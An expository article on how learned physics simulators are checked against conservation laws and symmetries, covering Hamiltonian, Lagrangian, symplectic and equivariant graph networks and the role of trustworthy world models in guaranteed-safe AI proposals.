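# Checking learned simulators against conservation laws and symmetry constraints

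## Conserved quantities, symmetries and learned simulators

A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recorded or computed motion to predict how a physical system will move. Researchers build them for robot arms, plasmas, flowing grains and molecules, often because a conventional simulation takes too much computation to run many times. A learned simulator can also be one component of a world model, a model of how an environment responds over time that a person or an AI system uses to predict or plan.

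Physics puts exact requirements on motion. An isolated system conserves its total energy, for example, and a molecule behaves the same whichever way it faces. Fitting a network to examples doesn't ensure that it meets such requirements exactly. Some network designs guarantee one or two of them. For other designs, the only option is to run the network and measure how badly it violates each requirement.

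### A mass on a spring

A block on a frictionless table is attached to a wall by a spring. Its position q, measured from the point of rest, and its momentum p together determine all of its future motion. The pair (q, p) is the state of the system, and the plane of all such pairs is its phase space. Larger systems need more numbers (a hundred atoms need 600, with three position coordinates and three momentum components for each atom), but their state and phase space are defined in the same way.

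With the mass and the stiffness both set to one, the energy is H = (q² + p²)/2. The first term is the energy stored in the spring and the second is the energy of motion. Hamilton's equations use H to give the rate of change of the state. In this case, q changes at the rate p, and p changes at the rate −q. Drawing this rate as an arrow at every point of the plane gives a vector field. A point that follows the arrows traces a path called a trajectory, which here is a circle of radius √(2H) around the origin. The energy stays constant along the trajectory because H changes at the rate q × p + p × (−q), which is zero.

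In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019), Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski used this spring as their first test. They trained an ordinary network on 25 noisy trajectories of 30 observations each, with the state as input and the two rates of change as output. They also trained a second network with energy conservation built in. The two fitted individual data points about equally well. But when the researchers ran each one forward from a starting state, the ordinary network's path spiralled away from the circle, as if the block were losing energy to friction. The data contained no friction, so the spiral was entirely the network's error.

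### Why small errors grow

A long prediction of this kind, which feeds each output back in as the next input, is called a rollout. Over one time step, the true motion turns the state through a small angle around the origin. Suppose the learned step turns it through the right angle but lands 0.1% too far out, so that the state spirals outward. The error looks small in a single prediction, but after 1,000 steps the radius has grown by a factor of 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, about 2.7, and the energy by a factor of 7.4. If each step lands 0.1% too far in, the radius shrinks to 37% of its true value and the energy to 14%.

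A trained network is usually a fixed function, so the same state always produces the same error. The spring returns to nearly the same states on every cycle, so any bias left over after one cycle recurs on the next. If the errors were instead random and independent, those in different directions would mostly cancel, leaving the radius wrong by about 3% after the same 1,000 steps.

A simulator can conserve energy perfectly and still put the block in the wrong place. If each learned step keeps the radius exactly but turns the state 0.001 radians too far, the energy stays correct, but after 1,000 steps the block is one radian ahead of where it should be, about a sixth of a cycle.

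Experiments also show that a model that obeys a conservation law can be less accurate in the short term than one that doesn't. In *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts*, Wang, Wei and Ling (2026) simulated charged particles along a line. They compared networks that predict the next state directly with a model that moves particles between neighbouring cells, so that whatever leaves one cell enters the next. The second model had the lower rollout error in 60 of 64 configurations, but the lower one-step error in only 19. I would not read this as a success for learning, and neither do they, because the conventional numerical scheme with no network was already almost exact, and a closely related scheme had generated the data.

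Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, measured energy directly. They trained a diffusion model, a network that generates output by removing noise in stages, on a spring, a pendulum and a projectile. After every step, they also nudged the state to bring a separately learned energy back towards its starting value. The rollouts stayed close to the true paths, yet their energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as it did along the true paths. Those ratios exaggerate the problem, because the true variation is only numerical residue and almost any error is enormous by comparison. But drift also had little time to show up as a wrong position, because the trajectories were short, with the spring completing only about half an oscillation.

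Drift also moves the state into regions the training data never covered, where the network's predictions tend to be even worse. One remedy is to train the network on its own rollouts. *TRACE* (2026) describes such a scheme for a simulator of granular material. The network runs unsupervised for a random number of steps, and training then corrects its predictions from the state it has reached. This limits the growth of errors but does not rule out any particular error.

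### Conserved quantities and symmetries

A conserved quantity is a function of the state that stays constant along every trajectory. It can take different values on different trajectories, as H does on circles of different sizes. Even the spring has conserved quantities other than energy, since H² and √H stay constant wherever H does. A network that has to find a conserved quantity for itself may therefore learn one other than energy. Bukowski and colleagues trained a network to output a number that stays constant along each trajectory and differs between trajectories. On the spring and the pendulum, its output had almost no correlation with the energy until they added a training term that tied the output to the known energy at the start of each trajectory.

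A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the laws of motion unchanged. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) write the condition for a network f as f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where g transforms the input x and ρ(g) is the corresponding transformation of the output. A function that satisfies this is equivariant. For example, if you rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms should rotate with it. Invariance is the case where ρ(g) does nothing, so that f(gx) = f(x). The molecule's energy, for instance, should stay the same when it is rotated. For the spring, swapping left and right turns (q, p) into (−q, −p). The energy does not change, so it is invariant, while both rates of change switch sign, so they are equivariant.

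In 1918, the mathematician Emmy Noether published the theorem that every continuous symmetry of a system's laws comes with a conserved quantity, provided the system's motion derives from an energy function or a related function, the Lagrangian. A symmetry is continuous if its transformation can be made as small as one likes, which is true of a rotation but not of a left-right swap.

| Change that leaves the laws the same | What stays constant | What would break it |
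|---|---|---|
| Shift in time | Energy | A spring whose stiffness changes during the day |
| Shift in space (translation) | Momentum | A wall that holds one end of the spring |
| Rotation | Angular momentum | Gravity pulling one way, for every axis but the vertical |

The law governing the block on its spring does not change with time, so the total energy of the block and spring is constant. The force on the block depends on its position relative to the fixed wall, so its momentum oscillates. If the spring joins two blocks instead of a block and a wall, the force depends only on their positions relative to each other, and their total momentum is constant.

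The condition about the energy function is easy to forget. *Noether's Theorem Under the Legendre Transform* (2014) states precisely that the symmetry has to preserve both the energy function and the symplectic structure, the geometric structure of Hamiltonian motion, which fixes phase-space volume. If the spring has a little drag, p changes at the rate −q − γp for some small positive γ. The rule still doesn't change with time, but the energy falls. Drag shrinks phase-space volume, which Hamiltonian motion never does, so the theorem does not apply. For the same reason, a network with exactly the right symmetry may still fail to conserve the matching quantity.

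### Three ways to respect a law

The surest way to make a learned simulator conserve energy is to build conservation into the network. For the spring, the network can output a single angle, and fixed code can rotate the state through that angle. The radius cannot change, whatever the weights are, so in exact arithmetic the energy is constant even before training, though the angle may be completely wrong. We call a property that holds for every setting of the weights a built-in constraint.

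Another option is to leave the network unconstrained and add a penalty to the training loss, such as a multiple of the squared change in energy over each step. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) describes this as a soft constraint, which rewards the network for tending towards conservation but doesn't force it to conserve anything. Even a penalty of exactly zero would show conservation only for the states on which it was evaluated. In *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) point out that structure in the architecture still applies when the robot uses the model, whereas a penalty acts only during training and affects later predictions only through the weights. Of the methods they survey, 71% put physics into the architecture.

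The remaining option is to have the simulator learn the law from data, perhaps with some help. Domina and colleagues studied a force model, a network that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. The model had no built-in rotational symmetry and learned it from randomly rotated examples. They measured how far its outputs departed from rotational symmetry and compared that with its total error. The median ratio was 10% for energies and 31% for forces that the network output directly. The learned symmetry was therefore close enough for many purposes, but not exact.

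*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) distinguishes architecture, penalties and extra data by how they affect the set of functions a network can represent. Architecture removes functions from that set. A penalty leaves the set unchanged but steers training towards one part of it, and extra data only influence which function training selects.

A built-in law does not always improve a simulator, because the system may not obey it. Greydanus and colleagues also used measurements from a real pendulum, which slowly lost energy to friction. Their energy-conserving network wrongly kept the energy roughly constant. Otto, Zolman and colleagues (2023) note in *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* that gravity, friction and other outside forces break many textbook symmetries. They propose a penalty that favours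 symmetric models but lets the model break a symmetry when the data give enough evidence against it.

### Proofs and tests

A proof that a simulator conserves energy covers every state in a stated domain, while a test covers only the states tried. The rotating-angle network provably conserves energy because its code only rotates points about the origin, which preserves q² + p². For the ordinary network, we can only inspect rollouts, and a thousand good ones don't guarantee that the next will be good.

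Testing amounts to proof when it covers every possible input. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out this exception to Edsger Dijkstra's maxim of the same name. The exception is of little practical use here because the spring's state, stored as two 32-bit numbers, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. Checking a billion of them a second would take nearly 600 years.

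Passing even a well-chosen test can be weak evidence that a simulator is correct. *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators* (2026) proposes checking that two short steps give the same result as one step of twice the length, which must hold for any system whose laws do not change with time. A large mismatch is good evidence of a fault. But a learned model of a spring can pass this test perfectly and still gain energy without limit. This happens if its path in phase space rotates at the right speed while the radius grows by a fixed percentage per second.

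Neural network verification can also provide proof after training, by trying to show that a trained network has a property for all inputs in a given region. Developers of verification tools have competed every year since 2020, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Size is the main obstacle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks of more than a few million neurons remain difficult to verify. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich argue that scale also makes guarantees by design increasingly impractical, and that physicists will have to rely more on systematic checks of trained models.

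### Why the physics of a world model matters

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-stakes AI systems supply quantitative safety guarantees. Their scheme has three parts: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so people need to be able to trust that model.

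Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the block on the spring will never hit a barrier, but uses the simulator that shrinks the swing by 0.1% at each step. After 1,000 steps, the simulated block swings only 37% as far as the real one. The engineer could correctly prove that the simulated block never hits the barrier from then on, even though the real block could hit it on the next swing.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, then the policy should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this bound is again 37%. A guarantee over a long horizon therefore needs either a very small probability of error at each step or some reason why dangerous errors cannot occur, and a conservation law might provide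 such a reason.

They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked, on a scale from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Level 4 is for models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law, a much stronger property than obeying one conservation law. Predictive accuracy alone does not move a model up the scale. After reviewing 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors in the dynamics can turn into unsafe decisions. Visual plausibility is not enough either. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) treats it as independent of physical consistency, and places current generative video models high on the first and low on the second.

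Even a simulator with perfect dynamics would leave some safety questions open. One example, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is whether a molecule is toxic to people, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

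## What Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks guarantee

The network that rotates the spring's state through a learned angle conserves energy only because its designer already knew the energy function. For most systems people want to simulate, that function is unknown. A Hamiltonian network learns a function Ĥ to stand in for the true energy H, and the motion it predicts always keeps Ĥ constant. A Lagrangian network gives a similar guarantee using positions and velocities instead of positions and momenta. Both networks conserve the learned energy, which may not resemble the true energy.

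### How a Hamiltonian network predicts motion

Where the ordinary network that Greydanus and colleagues trained on the spring outputs two rates of change, their Hamiltonian network outputs a single number, Ĥ(q, p). A program then differentiates this number with respect to q and p by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through the network layer by layer and is exact apart from rounding. Hamilton's equations turn the derivatives into rates of change:

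q̇ = ∂Ĥ/∂p,  ṗ = −∂Ĥ/∂q

A dot marks a rate of change over time, and ∂Ĥ/∂p is the slope of Ĥ when p varies and q stays fixed. If the network has learned the spring's energy, (q² + p²)/2, the equations give the correct rates, q̇ = p and ṗ = −q.

Training adjusts the weights until these rates match the data. Jing, Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning Structure-Preserving Dynamics*, use the loss

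|q̇ − ∂Ĥ/∂p|² + |ṗ + ∂Ĥ/∂q|²

where q̇ and ṗ are now the observed rates. Nobody has to measure the energy. Many recordings contain only states, however, and estimating rates from the differences between successive states amplifies noise. Lutter and Peters (2021), in *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models*, describe an alternative, which is to integrate the predicted rates over one time step and compare the result with the next recorded state.

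### Why the learned energy stays constant

Write z for the whole state (q, p) and ∇Ĥ for the list of all the derivatives of Ĥ. Hamilton's equations then become ż = J∇Ĥ, where J is the matrix with rows (0, I) and (−I, 0), and I is the identity matrix. J is antisymmetric: transposing it changes its sign. By the chain rule,

dĤ/dt = ∇Ĥᵀż = ∇ĤᵀJ∇Ĥ

The right-hand side is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, ∇ĤᵀJᵀ∇Ĥ. Because Jᵀ = −J, this transpose is also the negative of the right-hand side, so both must be zero and Ĥ never changes. For a single pair (q, p), the gradient points straight uphill on the surface of Ĥ and J turns it through a right angle, so the state moves along a contour line, where Ĥ is constant.

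The argument doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds even for an untrained network. It assumes that the state follows the equations exactly, but a computer takes finite steps, which can let Ĥ drift a little. The argument also holds when one network models many systems. Jing and colleagues use a short numerical code to adjust the network's weights to a specific system, such as a pendulum of a particular mass and length. The code stays fixed during a rollout, so each version of Ĥ is constant along its own trajectories.

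Phase-space volume also stays constant. As a small cloud of starting states moves, its volume changes at a rate given by the divergence of the vector field, which is the sum over all pairs of ∂q̇ᵢ/∂qᵢ + ∂ṗᵢ/∂pᵢ. Under Hamilton's equations, each pair contributes ∂²Ĥ/∂qᵢ∂pᵢ − ∂²Ĥ/∂pᵢ∂qᵢ. This is zero if Ĥ has continuous second derivatives, because the order of differentiation then doesn't matter. The ordinary network's inward spiral is therefore impossible here, since it would shrink the cloud towards the origin.

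In 1899, Poincaré proved the stronger result that Hamiltonian motion is symplectic, as *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) recounts. This means that MᵀJM = J, where M is the matrix of derivatives of the later state with respect to the earlier one. For a single pair (q, p), this is the same as preserving area. For several pairs, it implies that volume is constant and also restricts how the motion can stretch and twist the cloud.

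### What a constant Ĥ leaves open

If the network outputs the same number for every state, all its derivatives are zero, so it predicts that the block never moves, wherever it starts. This simulator is useless, but it conserves phase-space volume, the true energy and Ĥ, so only the training data can rule it out.

A less extreme case is a network that has learned Ĥ = (q² + 4p²)/2 for the spring. From the starting state (1, 0), it follows an ellipse through (0, −½) and (0, ½). Ĥ stays at ½, while the true energy falls to ⅛ and recovers twice in every cycle.

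A constant Ĥ also doesn't keep the motion bounded. Lutter and Peters warn that a learned potential energy can fall without limit, especially outside the training data, and accelerate the system indefinitely. For example, if Ĥ = (p² − q²)/2 and the system starts at q = p = 1, both q and p grow as eᵗ and pass 22,000 after ten units of time, while Ĥ stays at zero.

Results on simple systems are better than these examples might suggest. Greydanus and colleagues found that the quantity their networks conserved closely followed the true energy, apart from a constant offset. The offset does not change the predicted motion because Hamilton's equations use only derivatives of the energy.

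For the same reason, an Ĥ that is accurate almost everywhere can still give bad predictions. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition*, point out that Hamiltonian structure doesn't make the learned energy accurate. At any state, the error in the predicted rate of change has the same size as the gradient of Ĥ − H, so a small ripple in the energy error can cause a large error in the predicted rate of change. In one of their test systems, a chain of masses, they add a term (a/k)(1 − cos ks) to the energy of each spring, where s is the spring's stretch and a is 0.5. With k = 100, a network that misses this term gets the energy of a spring wrong by at most 0.01, but the force wrong by up to 0.5. This sort of error is to be expected, because networks tend to learn smooth variation before fine detail.

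To address this, Li and colleagues build Ĥ from separate kinetic and potential parts, each a sum of terms that depend on only a few neighbouring masses. The same small networks serve every position along the chain, so every spring supplies training examples for them. The model uses neighbourhoods of several sizes and learns how much weight to give each. The sum is still a single number, so the conservation proof applies unchanged. The model is also more likely to be accurate at energies above those in the training data, because a new state of the whole chain may consist of local states that the training data covers. Li and colleagues report more accurate rollouts than with a standard Hamiltonian network, but the designer has to know which parts of the system interact.

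### Lagrangian networks

Hamilton's equations require canonical momentum. For a block on a spring, this is mass times velocity, but in other systems its relation to velocity can be more complicated. Instruments usually record positions and velocities rather than canonical momentum.

Giving a Hamiltonian network the velocity v in place of the momentum p does not generally work. The first equation becomes q̇ = ∂Ĥ/∂v, and since q̇ is v, Ĥ has to be v²/2 + V(q) for some function V. The second equation then gives an acceleration of −dV/dq, which cannot depend on velocity. The acceleration of a particle close to the speed of light does depend on velocity, because a steady force accelerates it less and less as it speeds up.

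Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, argue that velocity can replace momentum whenever each determines the other. I don't think this is right in general. The fast particle's velocity and momentum determine each other, but converting between them preserves only the trajectories, not the form of Hamilton's equations. The substitution works for a single block on a spring, where momentum is a constant multiple of velocity.

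Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by learning a different function, the Lagrangian L̂(q, q̇). In ordinary mechanics the true Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy. The motion follows from the Euler–Lagrange equation:

d/dt(∂L̂/∂q̇) = ∂L̂/∂q

Expanding the left side with the chain rule gives Aq̈ + Bq̇, where q̈ is the acceleration, A is the matrix of second derivatives of L̂ with respect to the velocities, and B is the matrix of mixed derivatives with respect to velocity and position. Solving for the acceleration gives

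q̈ = A⁻¹(∂L̂/∂q − Bq̇)

For the spring, L = (q̇² − q²)/2, so A is 1, B is 0 and the acceleration is −q. The network doesn't need canonical momenta as input because its learned Lagrangian defines its own, ∂L̂/∂q̇.

The conserved quantity is Ê = q̇ᵀ∂L̂/∂q̇ − L̂, which for the spring is (q̇² + q²)/2. In the time derivative of Ê, the two q̈ᵀ∂L̂/∂q̇ terms cancel, leaving q̇ᵀ multiplied by the difference between the two sides of the Euler–Lagrange equation, which is zero.

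Cranmer and colleagues tested both designs on a fast particle. The Hamiltonian network failed when given velocities but succeeded when given canonical momenta, while the Lagrangian network succeeded with velocities. The Lagrangian they wrote down for the particle isn't the standard relativistic one, but it also gives a momentum that isn't proportional to velocity, so the comparison is still valid.

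The Lagrangian guarantee, unlike the Hamiltonian one, requires A to have an inverse. *Lagrangian neural networks for nonholonomic mechanics* (2024) calls a Lagrangian regular when it meets this condition. A freely learned L̂ need not be regular. If L̂ is constant, for example, A is zero and the equation does not determine any acceleration. Cranmer and colleagues use a pseudoinverse, which returns an answer even when A has no inverse, but that answer may not satisfy the Euler–Lagrange equation. If it doesn't, the proof no longer applies. Even when A has an inverse, if A is nearly singular, the inverse turns small errors into huge accelerations. Lutter and Peters saw some rollouts diverge for this reason.

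A Lagrangian network can predict motion perfectly and still learn a Lagrangian that differs from the true one. Multiplying L̂ by a nonzero constant, adding a constant, or adding a term such as q̇f(q) leaves the motion unchanged. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026) attributes the mismatch between its learned and true Lagrangians to a term of this last kind. Such a term does not affect Ê, but multiplying L̂ by a constant rescales Ê, and a negative constant also reverses its sign. By contrast, a Hamiltonian network that matches every rate of change in a connected region has the true energy there, up to an added constant.

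### Mass matrices and rigid parts

Deep Lagrangian Networks, which came before the more general design, avoid the singular matrix by fixing the kinetic energy as ½q̇ᵀM(q)q̇, where the mass matrix M(q) takes the place of A. In the version Lutter and Peters describe, one network outputs the potential energy V(q) and another outputs a triangular matrix K(q), from which the program computes M = KKᵀ + εI for a small positive ε. Then q̇ᵀMq̇ is at least ε|q̇|² for any weights, so every motion has positive kinetic energy and M always has an inverse. The fixed form makes the networks less general, since, as Cranmer and colleagues point out, neither a fast relativistic particle nor a charged particle in a magnetic field has kinetic energy of this form.

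The original version, from *Deep Lagrangian Networks* (Lutter, Ritter and Peters, 2019), outputs the gravitational forces directly instead of differentiating a potential. With two or more joints, these forces need not come from any potential energy, so a robot arm could gain energy by moving around a closed loop. Therefore, only the later version guarantees conservation.

The choice of coordinates also affects how hard the functions are to learn. For a chain of pendulums described by its angles, M contains terms such as cos(qᵢ − qⱼ), which change as the chain swings. In Cartesian coordinates, M contains only the constant masses, and the potential energy is proportional to height. However, these coordinates do not enforce the fixed lengths of the rods.

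Finzi, Wang and Wilson (2020), in *Simplifying Hamiltonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks via Explicit Constraints*, therefore state the constraints as equations. For one pendulum with a rod of length one, the equation is x² + y² = 1, so the velocity must be at right angles to the rod. At each moment the program solves for the correction to J∇Ĥ that keeps both conditions true. Ĥ is still constant, by the same kind of antisymmetry argument as before. They report errors 10 to 100 times smaller than those of networks that use angles. However, someone has to know the constraints in advance, and *Physics-enhanced Neural Networks in the Small Data Regime* (2021) notes that the method must solve a system of linear equations at every step.

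### Networks that are symplectic maps

The guarantees described so far concern continuous motion. *SympNets* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds the symplectic structure into the time step. Its network takes the current state and outputs the state a time h later, without an energy function or numerical integrator.

One layer leaves p unchanged and shifts q by an amount that depends on p, and the next leaves q unchanged and shifts p by an amount that depends on q. For a single pair of q and p, each layer is a shear, like pushing the top of a deck of cards sideways, so it preserves area. For several pairs, the shift must also be the gradient of some function, which the architecture ensures. A linear layer, for instance, uses a matrix of the form A + Aᵀ, which is symmetric for any A. A composition of symplectic maps is symplectic, so the whole network is symplectic for any weights. Jin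 and colleagues prove that such networks can approximate any symplectic map as closely as desired. Apart from rounding, the guarantee applies to the steps the computer actually takes.

A SympNet preserves area, so it cannot represent a step that lands 0.1% too far from the origin from every state, which would enlarge areas by about 0.2%. The map from (q, p) to (2q, p/2) does preserve area, so a SympNet can represent it, even though it quadruples the spring's true energy at every step when started from (1, 0). Some symplectic maps conserve no global energy function, and Chen and colleagues give the standard map of accelerator physics as an example.

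A SympNet that predicts well may also reveal little about the energy. Tapley (2024), in *Symplectic Neural Networks Based on Dynamical Systems*, trained one on a system with H = (p² + 2pq + 3q²)/2. Each layer is the exact motion under its own energy function, but these functions were large compared with H, and their sum was not close to it. The layers moved the state a long way in opposite directions, and these moves nearly cancelled. Tapley's own layers use q and p together and make smaller moves. In this example, their energies add up to an approximation of H that can be inspected as the learned energy. Its error is proportional to h, and further terms can reduce it.

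Symplectic maps can also help with large systems. Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale*, note that Hamiltonian networks have mostly been applied to systems with only two to five dimensions. They compress a large state into a few positions and momenta, run a Hamiltonian network on those, and expand the result back to the full state. Restrictions on the weights make the expansion symplectic by construction, and the small model conserves its own energy. The researchers tested the method on systems including a simulated cloth. The guarantee does not cover what the compression discards. For example, if the expansion cannot represent a certain wrinkle in the cloth, no prediction will contain it.

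### Friction, contact and control

Greydanus and colleagues call their network's inability to account for friction a fundamental limitation. Motors also break the assumption of constant energy, but they are easier to include. In a Deep Lagrangian Network with joint forces τ, the learned energy changes at the rate q̇ᵀτ, the power that the motors supply. Contact is harder to include because a foot that strikes the floor changes velocity almost instantly. Lutter and Peters explain that modelling friction at a contact also requires knowing where the contact is and how forces there act on the joints.

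Port-Hamiltonian networks add damping and outside forces to Hamilton's equations. *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) gives the form

q̇ = ∂Ĥ/∂p,  ṗ = −∂Ĥ/∂q − D∂Ĥ/∂p + G(q)u

where D is a damping matrix, u is an outside input such as a motor command, and G(q) determines how the input acts. The original terms cancel as before, leaving an energy balance:

dĤ/dt = −(∂Ĥ/∂p)ᵀD(∂Ĥ/∂p) + (∂Ĥ/∂p)ᵀG(q)u

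For a spring with drag γ and an applied force u, this rate is −γp² + pu. If D is positive semidefinite, which a designer can ensure by computing it as KKᵀ, the first term is never positive, so Ĥ cannot rise by more than the work the input does. This guarantee is weaker than conservation, since a network that overestimates friction tenfold also satisfies it.

*Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Learning Explicit Time-Dependent Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes a network that separately learns the Hamiltonian Ĥ, a damping term N and a time-varying force F. In a later account of this design, *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025), the damping enters as +N∂Ĥ/∂p. With that sign, the damping can add energy to the system unless something else keeps N from being positive.

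The outside force can also replace the force that Ĥ should supply. If the outside force can depend on the state, a network can reproduce the frictionless spring perfectly with Ĥ = p²/2 and a force of −q, even though this Ĥ leaves out the energy in the spring and so isn't constant. Lutter and Peters warn of this problem with learned motor models and recommend penalising large forces, which makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

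Chen and colleagues describe another design, the dissipative Hamiltonian network, which learns a second function R̂ for the friction. It adds ∂R̂/∂q to q̇ and ∂R̂/∂p to ṗ, so Ĥ changes at the rate ∇Ĥᵀ∇R̂, which can be positive or negative unless R̂ is restricted. For a single pair (q, p), the two functions together can represent any smooth vector field, so the structure rules out no smooth dynamics, although it may still help a person separate friction from the rest of the motion.

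Metriplectic networks, which Jing and colleagues also test, restore exact energy conservation by including heat. The energy the block loses to friction warms the table, so total energy stays constant while entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread out, never decreases. These models must include heat or entropy as well as motion, and a recording of positions and momenta contains neither.

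## What equivariant graph networks guarantee

A Hamiltonian network keeps its learned energy constant over time, but that energy can still depend on the system's orientation. A simulated molecule may therefore move differently if it faces a different way than it did in the training data. Equivariant graph networks prevent this for every setting of their weights. Equivariance alone does not conserve anything, though. To conserve momentum, a network also needs forces that sum to zero over all the particles, which it can compute by pairing every force with an equal and opposite one or by differentiating a translation-invariant energy.

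### Particles, messages and updates

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020) uses graphs to simulate water, sand and a sticky material called goop, with up to about 20,000 particles. Each particle is a node, and an edge joins any two particles closer than a fixed radius.

At each time step, small networks convert each particle's recent velocities and material into a list of numbers called features, and do the same for the displacement along each edge. Another small network computes a message for each edge from the edge's features and those of the two particles it joins. The program adds up the messages arriving at each particle and uses the sum to update that particle's features. After several rounds, a final network turns each particle's features into an acceleration, fixed code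 uses the accelerations to move the particles, and the program redraws the edges.

The simulator applies the same small networks to every particle and edge, so it can handle any number of particles, and renumbering them only renumbers the output. The predictions of one version also don't depend on where the system is, because its inputs include displacements between particles but not absolute positions. They can still depend on direction, because an ordinary network receives the displacements (1, 0) and (0, 1) as two different inputs, so a neighbour on the right can have a different effect from a neighbour above.

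### A layer that rotates with its input

Satorras, Hoogeboom and Welling (2021), in *E(n) Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, solve this problem by giving the learned functions distances instead of displacements. In their network, the EGNN, each particle i has a position xᵢ and features hᵢ, such as its charge or chemical element. One layer computes

mᵢⱼ = φₑ(hᵢ, hⱼ, |xᵢ − xⱼ|², aᵢⱼ)

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + C Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ) φₓ(mᵢⱼ)

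mᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ

hᵢ′ = φₕ(hᵢ, mᵢ)

The sums run over every particle j other than i. The three functions φ are small learned networks, aᵢⱼ is anything already known about the pair, and C is one divided by the number of other particles. The network φₓ outputs a single number, which determines how far particle i moves towards or away from particle j.

To prove equivariance, rotate the whole system with a matrix Q and shift it by a vector g, so that every xᵢ becomes Qxᵢ + g. A rotation matrix satisfies QᵀQ = I. The initial features must contain no absolute positions or directions, so they stay the same. Now take the four lines in order:

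1. The shift cancels in the difference between two positions, leaving Q(xᵢ − xⱼ). Its squared length is (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀQᵀQ(xᵢ − xⱼ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|², so the message does not change.
2. The new position is Qxᵢ + g + C Σⱼ Q(xᵢ − xⱼ) φₓ(mᵢⱼ). Taking Q outside the sum gives Qxᵢ′ + g, which is the original output rotated and shifted.
3. The messages are the same as before, so their sum is too.
4. The new features depend only on the old features and that sum, so they don't change either.

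The next layer therefore receives rotated and shifted positions with unchanged features, and the same argument applies to it. The proof holds for any weights, so equivariance is a built-in constraint.

For particles already in motion, Satorras and colleagues replace the second line with vᵢ′ = φᵥ(hᵢ)vᵢ + C Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ) φₓ(mᵢⱼ) and xᵢ′ = xᵢ + vᵢ′, where vᵢ is the initial velocity. The proof still works because velocities rotate with Q and are unchanged by a shift.

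Equivariance doesn't guarantee that a network is accurate. Satorras and colleagues used several networks to predict the positions of five charged particles 1,000 time steps ahead. The EGNN, which is equivariant, had a mean squared error of 0.0071, against 0.0107 for an ordinary graph network. But two other equivariant networks did worse than the ordinary one, with errors of 0.0155 and 0.0244.

### Features that are vectors and tensors

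The EGNN's features are plain numbers that stay the same under rotation. Some force models also give each atom features that rotate. *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such model, NequIP, and *MACE* (Batatia, Kovács and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea further.

Suppose an atom has two neighbours, both at distance one. In one molecule they are at a right angle, in the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). In another they are on opposite sides, in the directions (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). Adding up any function of the two distances gives the same result for both molecules. Adding up the directions gives a vector A, which is (1, 1, 0) for the first molecule and zero for the second. A rotates with the molecule, but the dot product A·A stays 2 for the first molecule and 0 for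 the second.

A is also zero for an atom with no neighbours, so a vector is not always enough. The matrix T = Σ(uuᵀ − I/3), where u is the direction of each neighbour, distinguishes these cases. It is zero when there are no neighbours, but for two neighbours on opposite sides it has 4/3, −2/3 and −2/3 on its diagonal. A rotation Q changes T into QTQᵀ. Because T is symmetric and its diagonal adds up to zero, it has five independent numbers.

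NequIP builds such features from spherical harmonics, which are standard functions of direction. Order 0 is a constant, order 1 is equivalent to the direction vector, and order 2 is equivalent to the five numbers in T. The network multiplies each harmonic by a learned function of distance. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the function's weights cannot affect how the result rotates.

To combine two features, NequIP multiplies their components and combines the products into groups that rotate separately. Two vectors give nine products, which combine into the dot product (one number), the cross product (three) and a matrix like T (five). Applying an ordinary activation function to each component would break equivariance. For instance, replacing negative numbers with zero leaves (1, 0, 0) unchanged but turns (−1, 0, 0), the same vector after half a turn, into (0, 0, 0). NequIP instead multiplies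 the whole vector by a number computed from features that don't rotate.

MACE multiplies the sums over neighbours. Since A is such a sum, A·A contains the cosine of the angle between every pair of neighbours, so the program doesn't have to loop over the pairs. A product of three sums describes the central atom and three neighbours at once. With these products, Batatia and colleagues needed only two rounds of messages on a test molecule, while models whose messages involve one neighbour at a time needed up to five.

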